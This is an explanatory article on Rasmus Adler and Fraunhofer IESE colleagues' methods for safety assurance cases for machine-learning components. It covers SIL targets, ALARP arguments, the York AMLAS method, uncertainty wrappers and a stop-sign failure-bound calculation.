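# Rasmus Adler on safety assurance cases for machine-learning components

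## Why Adler holds that existing software safety rules do not fit neural networks

Functional safety is the branch of engineering for machines whose safety depends on their electronics and software working properly, such as a press with a sensor that stops it when a hand comes near. Its main standards date from when people wrote all of that software line by line. Engineers now want to use machine-learning components, whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data, for jobs like recognising a pedestrian, but the standards give them little help with this.

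Rasmus Adler is programme manager for autonomous systems at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, according to *Dr.-Ing. Rasmus Adler*, a profile by bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation. He has worked on software safety since 2006, according to a profile from the research network ICT-AGRI-FOOD. He wrote his doctorate on the safety of adaptive systems and then spent several years on industrial and research projects, where he got to know the safety standards he criticises, including those of the car, railway, automation and medical industries.

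Adler often writes with Michael Kläs (also spelled Klaes), a colleague at the institute. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) argue that the usual method, in which developers pick safety measures from tables, will hardly work for neural networks. They propose that developers write an assurance case, in which they argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable and that the failure rate meets a target.

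### An assurance case for a power cable

An assurance case is a reviewable argument that links a claim to evidence through stated steps and assumptions. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. In an article for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, Adler and Kläs explain the idea using a power cable as an example.

The top claim is that a product is safe. A reasoning step connects this claim to a premise: the product is safe if the electrical hazard is under control. That premise is also a claim that needs support, in this case that the cable is undamaged, which in turn depends on adequate insulation. Evidence, such as the results of an insulation test, then supports the insulation claim directly. Some steps hold only under assumptions, such as that the user has experience or that the current stays below a certain level, and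 the developers record these in the case.

This simple example shows how a written argument helps a reviewer. A reviewer could object that a product with a perfect cable may still crush somebody's finger, so "the electrical hazard is under control" is not enough to conclude that "the product is safe". Reviewers can only raise this objection if the developers wrote down the step from the first claim to the second.

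### How a risk turns into a list of measures

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety. A light barrier, for example, shuts a machine down when somebody reaches in. Developers applying the standard ask what happens if the barrier fails to trigger or triggers at the wrong moment, since a sudden stop can also be dangerous. They rate the risk of each failure on a few parameters, and a set of rules converts the ratings into a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest.

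Carmakers use a variant that rates severity, exposure (how often the situation comes up) and controllability (whether the driver can still prevent harm). *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) applies it to neural networks in automated driving. A perception result that comes too late for braking gets the worst controllability rating because no driver can take over in time.

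The SIL then determines how much the developers have to do. The standard's tables for the steps of software development show which measures apply at each level. Restricting the programming language and inspecting the code are typical practices for ordinary software. Developers have some freedom, because different combinations of measures can satisfy the same SIL.

Each SIL also comes with a target failure probability, but Adler and Klaes point out that these targets cover only random hardware faults, because IEC 61508 treats all software faults as systematic. A relay wears out, and with enough relays an engineer can estimate how often that happens. A systematic fault, such as a programming mistake, is present in every copy from the first day and gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*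 that aviation guidelines also deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software, and that developers work with more rigour the worse the effects of a failure would be.

Where does that leave a neural network? Once training has ended, the same image always produces the same answer, so the network's errors are systematic too. But Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, shows that a network can still have a failure probability if the randomness comes from the inputs:

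P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the input x occurs in use, and w(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum is therefore the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. One could write the same sum for ordinary code. The difference is mainly practical, because a programmer who finds a mistake in such code can usually repair it, while the developers of a network expect some errors to remain after everything they have tried.

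### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Some of the problems Adler and Klaes describe would exist even without neural networks. Traditional protective functions are simple. For example, a mobile robot makes an emergency stop when it meets an obstacle. This is easy to check but wastes a lot of working time, so manufacturers would rather have the robot steer around people. To do that safely, its software has to predict how fast and in which direction a person will move, and allow for people hidden from its sensors.

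Each of these predictions depends on assumptions about the surroundings, and it is hard to be sure of identifying every assumption. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. The camera works only if their clothes let enough heat through, so a thick winter jacket might prevent detection.

A specification can also miss situations that its developers did not foresee. Suppose a robot works in an open yard and its developers never thought about bicycles. The robot may perform the evasive manoeuvre exactly as specified, yet that manoeuvre may be wrong for a bicycle. More testing against the specification won't reveal this, because the mistake is in the specification.

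An audit under the existing standards can easily miss both problems. The auditor can check every required document, but the argument that those documents show the machine is safe is implicit. According to Adler and Klaes, that becomes a problem once an assumption behind the standard stops being true, such as the assumption that safety functions are fairly simple. A hand-written evasion routine would have the same problem. Machine learning matters here mainly because such routines need it for perception.

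### The search for a table that fits

Adler holds that the tables for ordinary software don't fit neural networks, and he began by working towards new ones. In *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (2019), Adler, Akram and colleagues wanted a catalogue of good practice for "hardening" networks, which means making the network itself dependable enough for safety-critical use. They hoped its methods could one day become requirements, as proven software methods already are in the car industry.

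Their paper is a mapping study, a survey that sorts a field's literature into categories. It covers what makes neural networks difficult to use in safety-critical applications and which methods have been proposed to address those difficulties. The team went through 13 rounds of search terms and ran the final search in September 2018 on Scopus, a database of scholarly papers. The search returned 885 papers. Pairs of researchers screened the titles, and the abstracts when they were unsure, which left 185. Checking the full texts reduced these to 43.

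The team kept papers that dealt directly with methods or challenges. It kept papers about applications only if a wrong output from the network could itself lead to a hazard and the paper reported at least one problem with using the network. Systems with a separate safety channel did not qualify. The team excluded another 28 papers because it could not obtain the full text.

The researchers then tagged passages in the 43 papers and grouped the tags into ten challenges and 54 methods. The table shows how many methods they assigned to each challenge. One method can count towards several challenges.

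| Challenge | Methods, going by the literature | Methods, with the team's own additions |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | 19 | 23 |
| Assurance of safety-related properties | 8 | 9 |
| Safety at runtime | 8 | 9 |
| Suitably distributed training data | 8 | 8 |
| Noisy real-world data | 7 | 7 |
| Generalisation to new inputs | 5 | 8 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 5 |
| Development process | 4 | 6 |
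| Convergence of training | 1 | 2 |
| Deliberately manipulated inputs | 1 | 2 |

Every challenge therefore has some method against it. Adler and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the methods are good enough, and this can't be judged from the counts, which mostly measure how much attention a topic got. For example, the low figure for manipulated inputs comes from a search limited to safety papers, but machine-learning researchers were already publishing a great deal on the subject by 2018. The exact numbers may also be slightly off, since only one person tagged each paper.

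A closer look at the methods for verification shows why it is hard to turn such a catalogue into a table.

To test a network, developers keep part of their data out of training, run the network on it and count the errors. This estimates the failure probability in Pai's sense, as long as the test data resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. Establishing a very low rate takes a lot of data, though. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor for a simulated vehicle's perception that gave no false alarms in 100 trials of normal driving, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. By the same calculation, lowering that upper limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 37,000 trials without a false alarm.

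The study also lists differential testing, where developers give the same inputs to several networks built for the same task and look at the cases where their outputs differ. This can find errors without anyone labelling the images by hand, but it will miss any error that all the networks share.

Coverage measures estimate how thoroughly software has been tested. For ordinary code, developers can record which parts of the program ran during testing, and any part that never ran is untested. Neuron coverage applies the same idea to neural networks, counting a neuron as covered once some test input has pushed its output above a chosen threshold. But while a branch in a program usually corresponds to a case the programmer had in mind, a neuron may respond to many unrelated things, and it can be active both when the network is right and when it is wrong. Nobody has established what level of neuron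 coverage would be sufficient for a particular application, so a rule requiring 90% would be no better justified than one requiring 70% or 99%.

Formal verification gives the strongest results, because it proves a statement about every input in some region, including those that nobody tested. One method in the study computes how much input disturbance a network is guaranteed to tolerate. The proofs are hard, partly because networks contain nonlinear functions, which some methods replace with straight-line pieces. A more basic limit is that someone must state the claim mathematically before proving it. This is easy for "small changes to this image do not change the answer", but "the network finds every pedestrian" would require a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and engineers use a network largely because they lack such a definition.

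### How effective is effective enough?

Any new table would have to be about as effective for networks as the old ones are for ordinary software at the same SIL. Adler and Klaes don't see how anyone could check this, because the standards contain no measure of how effective the old tables are.

This objection seems right, but it applies equally to the tables for ordinary software, although ordinary software has decades of use in its favour. The objection also weakens the argument for assurance cases. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025), which Adler co-wrote, quotes the judgement that "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak". It adds that the same is true of many methods in software engineering, because good experiments are laborious and expensive.

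Adler and Klaes use error rates to argue against skipping the question of effectiveness and simply holding the network to the existing probability target for its SIL. At SIL 4, a safety function may fail between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ times per demand, or at most once in every 10,000 occasions on which it has to act. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. These rates are 10 to 10,000 times higher than SIL 4 allows.

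The error rates are from 2022 and have no citation, and models have improved since. Newer work on perception doesn't provide a direct replacement for them. *Taming Silent Failures* reports that its monitor caught 29 of 31 perception failures, missing about 6%, but those failures come from deliberately difficult simulated scenes and give little indication of the rate in normal use. SIL 4 is also the strictest level Adler and Klaes could have chosen. At SIL 1, the standard allows between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ failures per demand, which many of the classifiers in their range would meet.

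One wrong classification does not necessarily cause the safety function to fail. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are looking out for signs anyway, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, and the system may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The network gets 12 images of each sign, and the software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. Pai calculates that the system meets its limit if the network misses the sign in no more than one image out of ten. If the misses are independent of each other, the chance of seven or more among 12 images is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Under that assumption, a network with an error rate at the high end of Adler and Klaes's range gives a system with a failure rate inside the SIL 4 band.

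But the misses aren't independent, as Pai acknowledges. The images come from one camera in quick succession, and if low sun hides the sign in one, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, all 12 fail together and the system misses one sign in ten. Pai therefore uses the calculation only to set requirements, which developers would still have to verify with realistic, correlated images. How strongly the misses are correlated will depend on things like the camera, the weather and the airport. A general table probably couldn't settle that in advance, but developers can at least state it as an assumption in an assurance case for a reviewer to question.

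## How Adler and his colleagues structure the safety argument

Adler and Klaes require developers to do two things before making any argument about the machine-learning model itself. Developers have to argue that ordinary software could hardly do the job, and they have to limit the consequences of the model's failures as far as reasonably practicable, for example with plausibility checks or a fault-tolerant design. Machine builders already have to follow a similar order, trying to remove a hazard before they add a device that guards against it.

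These duties often leave a good deal of risk. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, including Adler, concede that a good architecture can make a learned component less critical but often can't remove it from the safety-critical path. For the remaining risk, Kläs, Adler and three colleagues at Fraunhofer proposed an argument in 2021 that splits near the top into two claims. One is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. The other is that the component meets a quantitative safety target, a maximum failure probability.

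### A robot that reads gestures

The Fraunhofer group's example is a mobile robot that carries material around a factory. Driverless vehicles already do this without AI in their safety functions, but they can interpret little of their surroundings, which limits their uses. A forklift driver watches how fast people are walking and where they are going, looks for eye contact, and drives on when waved through. To work as smoothly, a robot needs a component that recognises when a person has noticed the robot and is giving way.

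If this component misses a wave, the robot waits longer than it needs to, but if it detects a wave that nobody gave, the robot may drive towards a person who expects it to stop. The safety target therefore allows such false detections in no more than one of N cases.

The two prior duties apply here too. With ordinary software, the robot could stand still until everybody has left its path, so the developers would have to explain why waiting would waste too much working time. To limit the harm from a false detection, they might let the robot pass people only very slowly and keep a conventional distance sensor that stops it at close range.

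### Why the argument needs both claims

The group chose ALARP because machine learning changes so quickly that a fixed list of safety measures would soon be out of date. If a better training method appears at a bearable cost, developers can no longer claim ALARP without using it. But the best that anyone can reasonably do may still be too dangerous. In the group's example, a state-of-the-art traffic-sign recognition model might misread one stop sign in 200. A self-driving car that relied on this model would regularly ignore other people's right of way, even if nobody could improve the model at reasonable cost. What counts as "reasonable" also depends on the business case, which gives a manufacturer some room to argue for doing less.

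A target alone can be too lenient. Kläs and colleagues imagine a warning system for a risk so small that people have always accepted it without any warning. A warning that often fails to appear is still better than none, so one could defend a high permitted failure probability. The developers might then meet the target with a carelessly built model, but if another week's work would halve its failures, they would have to do that work under the ALARP claim.

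The claim that determines the cost varies from project to project. As developers work on a model, its failure rate usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If the model reaches its target early, the developers must keep improving it under ALARP. If it is still short of the target when further work has become disproportionately expensive, they must carry on anyway or give up the product. The true failure rate also has to be somewhat below the target for a test on a limited sample to confirm the target with confidence.

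### Where the target comes from

The group considers three criteria for setting the target. It says most existing products follow minimum endogenous mortality, because the functional safety standards rest on it. Under this criterion, a technical system must not add significantly to the risk of death that people already face. Dong and colleagues explain in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) that the baseline is the population with the lowest death rate. The permitted failure rates are therefore very low, and a learned component may be unable to achieve them.

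Another criterion, *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB, roughly "overall at least as good" in French), requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. But developers mostly use machine learning for things no earlier machine could do, so there may be no comparable system. For instance, no older factory robot recognizes gestures.

A positive risk balance compares the machine with people instead. For automated cars, it includes the expectation that they cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. The factory robot would have to be at least as safe as a forklift driver. The group uses this criterion in its example and notes that it can give less demanding targets than minimum endogenous mortality. A robot that is safer on average could still be more dangerous for a few workers, such as those who use a wheelchair. Somebody would also have to find out how often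 forklift drivers misread a gesture, which accident statistics probably don't record.

The group never works out N for its robot. Kläs and colleagues likewise assume that a target for the whole safety function exists, and that engineers can derive the component's share of it with established methods. Dong and colleagues describe a way to do this, in which engineers first search systematically for ways the system could deviate from its intended behaviour. They then draw a fault tree, which traces each possible accident back to the component failures that could cause it. They can use the tree and a tolerable accident probability to calculate how often each component can be allowed to fail. The learned component may need several rounds of retraining before it meets its limit.

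### What each phase of development contributes

The group organises the rest of the argument by the phases of the component's lifecycle, because any safety measure must belong to some phase. Developers could organise it around the known weaknesses of neural networks, but nobody can show that a list of weaknesses is complete. The table shows how each phase supports the two claims.

| Phase | Support for "as low as reasonably practicable" | Support for "the target is met" |
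|---|---|---|
| Specification | Sets the requirements that guide later work | Sets the target and the conditions in which it applies |
| Construction | Developers improve the model until further gains become too small | None |
| Analysis | Developers look for weaknesses and correct them | None |
| Testing | None | Developers estimate the failure probability on new data |
| Operation | Developers collect data for improvements, and the system reacts to uncertain outputs | Monitoring shows whether the conditions of use still match the specification |

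For construction, the group thinks it would make little sense to prescribe a particular type of model or a minimum number of passes through the training data. Developers trying different training settings should continue for as long as the model improves by a reasonable amount. They don't have to justify a fixed threshold, as they would with neuron coverage, because they only have to show that more effort was no longer improving the model enough. However, progress can also stop because developers are working on the wrong problem. For example, changing the training settings might stop helping when the real problem is that the training images show nobody wearing gloves.

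In both analysis and testing, developers run the model on data it was not trained on. They use the results of analysis to improve the model, but they must not use the test data this way. Suppose a team has 20 models that each make a false detection in 1% of cases, and tries all of them on the same 500 test cases. Each model should make about five errors. But if the models' errors are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one model makes two or fewer. A team that picks this model and reports its score will put the failure rate at 0.4% or less, when it is really 1%. Correcting a model after looking at its test errors has a similar effect, so a team that improves a model after it fails the test needs fresh test data.

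The group raises two objections to its own argument. The first, against the ALARP claim, is that engineers don't yet know enough about which measures work, or which combinations work best, to tell whether the developers chose well. The second, against the target claim, is that it has too little practical experience and evidence behind it. The group responds to both by proposing to collect data from products in use, which should help in the long run but can't do much for the first product on the market.

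### Connecting the cases of several companies

A manufacturer often buys a machine-learning component from a supplier and sells the finished machine to a factory. Adler and Klaes therefore want modular assurance cases, in which each company argues for its own part and the arguments fit together. The supplier's top claim is about the properties of the component, while the manufacturer has to claim that the whole system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The company that runs the system makes a similar claim for its actual use.

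For example, the supplier of the component that detects workers in the infrared camera's images might claim that the component always reports correctly whether a worker is in a certain area, provided that some assumptions hold. One assumption could be that the images are free of certain faults, such as a frozen picture. The camera's supplier can guarantee this in its own assurance case, and the manufacturer checks that the guarantee matches what the detection component needs.

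No other component can guarantee that a worker's clothes let enough heat through, so this assumption remains open and becomes a restriction on use. The factory may have to limit what its workers wear. The supplier has to state this restriction explicitly, so the factory knows in advance that a thick winter jacket could be a problem.

Adler and Kläs describe a digital format called a Digital Dependability Identity. Its core is an assurance case in a formal notation, linked to the hazard assessment, the system architecture and models of how errors spread from one part to another. A reviewer can trace an assumption back to its source, such as a fault tree. Software can also use the format to monitor assumptions while the machine is running, as Adler and Kläs explain in KAN's *Safety in AI systems*.

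Suppliers may not want to show customers the details of their assurance case, and a modular case lets them hide some of these. But each company has knowledge that others lack, and customers can't find mistakes in an argument they can't see. Adler and Klaes regard this conflict between trade secrets and safety as fundamental.

### The York method

The main alternative is the University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which first appeared in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Developers work through six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument pattern, a template for part of the safety case with blanks for the product's details.

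Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, argue for the method using the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. They start from the hazard that the car fails to stop. Engineers might decide how many signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles by comparing it with a careful and competent human driver. They can then use the number of signs over that distance to calculate the permitted probability of missing a single sign. The camera records each sign many times, so they can also calculate in how many of those images the component has to find the sign.

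In the example, the component must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of images, and the component must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The developers turn these requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a common measure that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The model has to reach this score in rain, fog and glare, and with damaged or partly hidden signs. The data requirements follow from the same analysis. The example uses German images for a car meant for British roads, so the developers have to remove images of signs that don't apply in Britain.

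AMLAS is stronger here than the Fraunhofer structure because a reviewer can trace the reason for any of these numbers back to a possible collision, whereas the gesture example leaves N unspecified. Outside York, Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) and counted 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. Such studies show that engineers can use AMLAS, but they don't yet show that it makes products safer.

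### The dispute over "sufficient"

Adler and Kläs object in their KAN article that AMLAS does not define what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system. This is true of AMLAS alone, because developers have to supply the safety requirements of the whole system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats AMLAS as one part of a larger safety case and handles the risk of the whole system with another York method, SACE. The Fraunhofer group also takes its target from outside the argument about the component, but its structure requires developers to state the risk acceptance criterion near the top, where a reviewer will see it.

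Wolny and colleagues, including Adler, repeated a more technical objection in 2025. AMLAS divides a claim about sufficient safety, over many steps, into claims that the training data are sufficiently good and that the trained model is sufficiently correct. These claims depend on each other. Suppose 2% of the gesture images have the wrong label. Some models will cope with this and others will learn the mistakes, so a reviewer can't judge whether the labels are good enough without knowing the model. The claim is divided so that a reviewer can settle each part separately, but this dependence prevents that.

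Wolny and colleagues credit this objection to the 2021 proposal, but the Fraunhofer group put it differently at the time. The group complained that developers could hardly show that their list of sub-claims was complete, and that existing patterns did not connect low-level measurements to a claim of sufficient safety. It suspected the cause was an unstated risk acceptance criterion, or a mix of several criteria.

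Under the Fraunhofer structure, the target half of the argument doesn't require anyone to decide how many wrong training labels are acceptable. Developers measure how often the finished model fails, and that measurement includes any harm done by bad labels. Label errors are harder to set aside in the ALARP half. Whether another week of correcting labels is worthwhile depends on the model, and better labels might allow a search that had levelled off to make progress again.

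The York researchers do not seem to have replied directly. Paterson and colleagues don't discuss the two-claim structure in their review of related work. Their method partly answers the objection, because developers also check the finished model against its requirements on separate verification data and return to earlier stages if it fails. However, Paterson and colleagues want this data to overrepresent difficult cases. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the error rate on such data doesn't estimate the probability of failure in normal use, which the Fraunhofer target requires. They also list how developers can justify their data requirements from a safety perspective as an open question, which comes close to conceding the objection.

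The two approaches may still be compatible. In 2022 Adler and Klaes were exploring whether their structure could count as one way of filling in AMLAS. This was part of LOPAAS, a three-year project meant to combine the approaches, in which their institute worked with York and a second Fraunhofer institute. In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) present a tool for building parts of an assurance case in the programming notebooks that data scientists already use. The paper has two co-authors from York and was partly funded by LOPAAS. Their example is a search for wrong labels in traffic-sign test images, which they justify with the ALARP criterion. They leave connecting the tool to York's AMLAS software for future work.

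When the LOPAAS project ended in June 2024, Fraunhofer IESE (2024) announced that the project's results had gone into several standards documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety. The announcement mentions work on safety cases but no combined argument structure, and according to Wolny and colleagues, TR 5469 does not cover safety cases. A year after the project ended, they still saw no consensus on when to use which structure. They propose to develop a public example from autonomous machinery that argues from the same evidence to the same conclusion in different structures, so that other engineers can say which they find more convincing.

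## How test results and runtime uncertainty are combined into one failure bound

To show that a component meets its safety target, developers need an upper limit on how often it will fail in use. A test on unseen data gives such a limit, but only for the conditions the data represent. The component may later run in other conditions, it may detect some of its own mistakes, and the test data may contain errors. In 2022, Kläs and colleagues, including Adler, published a formula that combines the test result with these three factors to give a single upper limit.

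### Where a model's errors come from

The formula builds on a classification by Kläs and A. M. Vollmer. Kläs explains it using traffic signs in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (2018). The classification separates three sources of uncertainty, including model fit and data quality. Model fit covers errors caused by limits in what the model learned. Data quality covers the additional errors caused by poor input, such as a dark or blurred image. Later papers call this "input quality", which avoids confusion with the quality of the test data.

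Scope compliance is about whether the model is running inside its target application scope, the conditions its developers intended and tested it for. A model tested on German signs is out of scope on American roads. It can also end up out of scope in Germany when the signs change. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017.

Developers can measure the first two kinds of error on representative test data, but not the third, because the test data by definition come from inside the scope.

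### The uncertainty wrapper

A test gives an average error rate, but a model will probably make more mistakes in fog than in sunshine. An uncertainty wrapper is software around the model that estimates how likely each output is to be wrong. Kläs and Sembach introduced it in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019).

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes how an uncertainty wrapper works. Developers choose quality factors that affect the model, such as rain or fog, and build a decision tree that uses them to sort situations into groups with similar error rates. For each group, they count the model's errors on unseen data and calculate an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. At runtime, the wrapper assigns the current image to a group and reports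 that group's limit as the uncertainty. A separate part of the wrapper estimates whether the model is outside its scope, for example from the GPS position, and the wrapper combines the two estimates.

A separate decision tree estimates the uncertainty because, as Kläs points out, this task needs different information from recognising a sign. Low resolution is a good reason to expect a mistake, but knowing about it doesn't help the model recognise the sign, so training tends to discard that information. Experts can also read and check a decision tree. However, a little more rain can move an image into another group and change the estimate abruptly. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) examines ways to reduce this problem.

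Developers sometimes leave out the scope part. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies wrappers to measurements from blood samples without a scope model, because all the samples came from the intended application. A hospital that used the software on other patients would have to check for itself that they fall within that application.

DIN SPEC 92005, titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is a free 46-page document from the German standards body DIN on quantifying uncertainty in machine learning. Fraunhofer IESE's article about it, *DIN SPEC 92005*, lists wrappers among its examples of how to meet the document's requirements. Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the document.

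### Acting on an uncertainty estimate

In *Handling Uncertainties of Data-Driven Models in Compliance with Safety Constraints*, Kläs, Adler and colleagues (2021) worked out one way for a machine to use the estimate. They argued for using a learned model to estimate how well the vehicle in front grips the road, which a following vehicle needs to know to keep a safe distance. Engineers normally assume that the leader has the best possible grip, because the follower is in most danger when the leader stops quickly. A model that estimates the actual grip could allow a shorter gap, but if its estimate is too low, the follower will drive too close.

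The follow-up paper *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways of handling runtime uncertainty. The simplest replaces the model's estimate with the worst case whenever the uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit. A more flexible method uses the uncertainty of every possible grip value to pick one high enough that the real grip is very unlikely to exceed it. Both methods have a variant whose limit depends on the situation, for example on whether a driver is supervising.

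The team simulated two vehicles at motorway speeds. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the worst-case assumption required an average gap of 14.7 metres. The simplest method reduced this to 12.6 metres, and the flexible method with a variable limit reduced it to 10.4 metres, 29% less than the worst-case gap. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the largest reduction was 13%.

These savings depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that the model's errors follow a bell curve. The permitted uncertainty was 10⁻⁵ with a supervising driver and 10⁻⁶ without one. Such small values would be hard to establish with a wrapper that relies on error counts, since reaching 10⁻⁵ at 99.99% confidence would take about 920,000 error-free images in a single group.

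*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024), which Adler co-wrote, acknowledges that in practice a wrapper's uncertainty estimate is often so high that the machine would take countermeasures too frequently. One remedy it mentions is to combine the estimates from several moments.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues tried this in their 2023 study, which Adler did not co-author. They used 1,307 series of images, each showing a German traffic sign as a car approaches it, and added artificial rain, dirt, blur and other defects based on German weather records. Combining the images in a series made recognition more accurate and improved the uncertainty estimates.

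The estimates can't be multiplied because errors in successive images aren't independent, as with Pai's airport signs. The lowest estimate in the series tends to be too optimistic, while using the highest loses much of the benefit. The team instead built another decision tree, which uses factors such as how many of the images agree with the combined answer.

### The stop-sign calculation

Kläs and colleagues explain their 2022 formula with the example of a car that has to stop at stop signs. A component decides from a camera image whether there is a stop sign. The dangerous failure is missing a sign without warning that the answer may be wrong. The example assumes a target of 0.002, so this may happen in at most 2 out of 1,000 images that show a stop sign. The developers must establish this with a confidence of 0.9999.

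Suppose first that the car only ever drives in Germany, that nothing there changes, and that the test data are perfect. The developers test the model on 100,000 images, all with stop signs, because only missed signs count as dangerous here. A model that misses exactly 0.2% of signs would miss about 200 of them on average, but a slightly worse model could also miss only 200 by luck. To rule this out at the required confidence, the developers can accept the model only if it misses fewer than 149 signs. Under these assumptions, the only requirement is that p_test, the upper limit on the miss rate calculated from the test, is at most 0.002.

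The next step allows for use outside the scope, which happens with probability p_oos:

P(dangerous failure) ≤ p_test(1 − p_oos) + p_oos

The first term covers images within the scope. The second covers everything else, where the formula assumes the component always fails. The example uses a p_oos of 0.0005, based on data about where cars have driven and how often signs have changed. This uses up 0.0005 of the target, so p_test can now be at most 0.0015. The value of p_oos rises over time because conditions gradually diverge from those in the test data.

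A monitor such as an uncertainty wrapper can raise the permitted value of p_test. If it flags an output as doubtful, the car can slow down or ask the driver to take over, so a flagged miss no longer counts as dangerous. In the example, the monitor catches 85 of 200 misses, or 42.5%. With so few cases, the developers can only be confident of catching at least about 30%, and they use this lower limit as p_detect. The permitted value of p_test then rises to about 0.0021.

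Finally, the car can notice some of the situations outside its scope. The example assumes that half of them occur because the car is abroad and that a GPS check recognises 99% of these. The probability of detecting use outside the scope, p_detectOOS, is therefore 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the complete formula is:

P(dangerous failure) ≤ p_test(1 − p_oos − p_detect) + p_oos(1 − p_detectOOS)

This allows a p_test of about 0.0025. Out of a million images with stop signs, about 500 come from outside the scope. The GPS check flags about half of these, and the remaining 250 are assumed to be failures. Inside the scope, a model with a miss rate of 0.0025 misses about 2,500 signs. The monitor catches 750 of these, leaving 1,750. The total is 2,000 failures in a million, which meets the target.

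### Situations outside the scope

The assumption that the component always fails outside its scope is very pessimistic. French stop signs look much like German ones, and a model built for German signs would probably recognise most of them. But there are infinitely many inputs outside the scope, so nobody can test a representative sample, and any lower failure rate would be a guess. The assumption also leaves some room for error elsewhere. If the component actually works in half of these situations, p_oos could be twice as high as the experts thought and the bound would still hold.

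For a similar reason, Kläs and colleagues give no credit for advanced detectors, which compare new inputs with the development data and raise an alarm when they differ too much. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm inside the scope, but they would again need a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs to measure what share of those it catches. Kläs and colleagues still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence, since they may catch something that nobody thought of.

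A GPS check is different because it tests for one known condition. Developers can use driving data to estimate how often cars cross the border, and they can find out how reliably GPS detects a crossing.

Fraunhofer IESE has since tried to turn the statistical distance between data sets into an uncertainty estimate. Its researchers took 1,500 batches of 50 samples on which a model's accuracy gradually declined, and fitted a curve relating the distance to the error rate. The curve does give an estimate, but it probably holds only for the kinds of change in those batches, so the original objection still seems to apply.

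### Wrong labels in the test data

The test result also depends on the test data. Kläs and colleagues require that the model has not seen the data during development, that the data represent the target application scope, and that the labels are correct. Developers could argue that they have reduced defects in the data as far as reasonably practicable, but the remaining defects still have to go into the calculation because, in the experience of Kläs and colleagues, making them small enough to ignore usually costs far more than is reasonable. Their calculation accounts for wrong labels and leaves the other defects for later work.

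They add the rate of label errors to the miss rate measured in the test, which assumes that every wrong label hides a real miss. This assumption is less extreme than it sounds, because images that are difficult for people to label are often difficult for the model too. A stop sign mislabelled as another sign would also be missing from a test set made up only of stop signs, so developers would have to look for such errors among the images they left out.

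The table shows what a label error rate of 0.001 does to the example.

| What the calculation includes | Highest permitted p_test | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Monitor for missed signs | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

In the basic case, the developers can now accept fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. At a label error rate of 0.2%, even a model with no misses would fail.

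Adler's colleagues later worked on reducing such errors. Jöckel and others from Fraunhofer IESE, the University of York, the machine manufacturer TRUMPF and the company NovelSense developed a notebook tool called pyAC. Adler is not an author. The tool links each claim about the test data to measures that could support it, and each measure to "blueprints", which are notebooks with step-by-step instructions and code. For the claim about labels, an algorithm flags labels that look wrong, and a person checks and corrects them. The notebook records the result and the data version so that an assessor can repeat the work.

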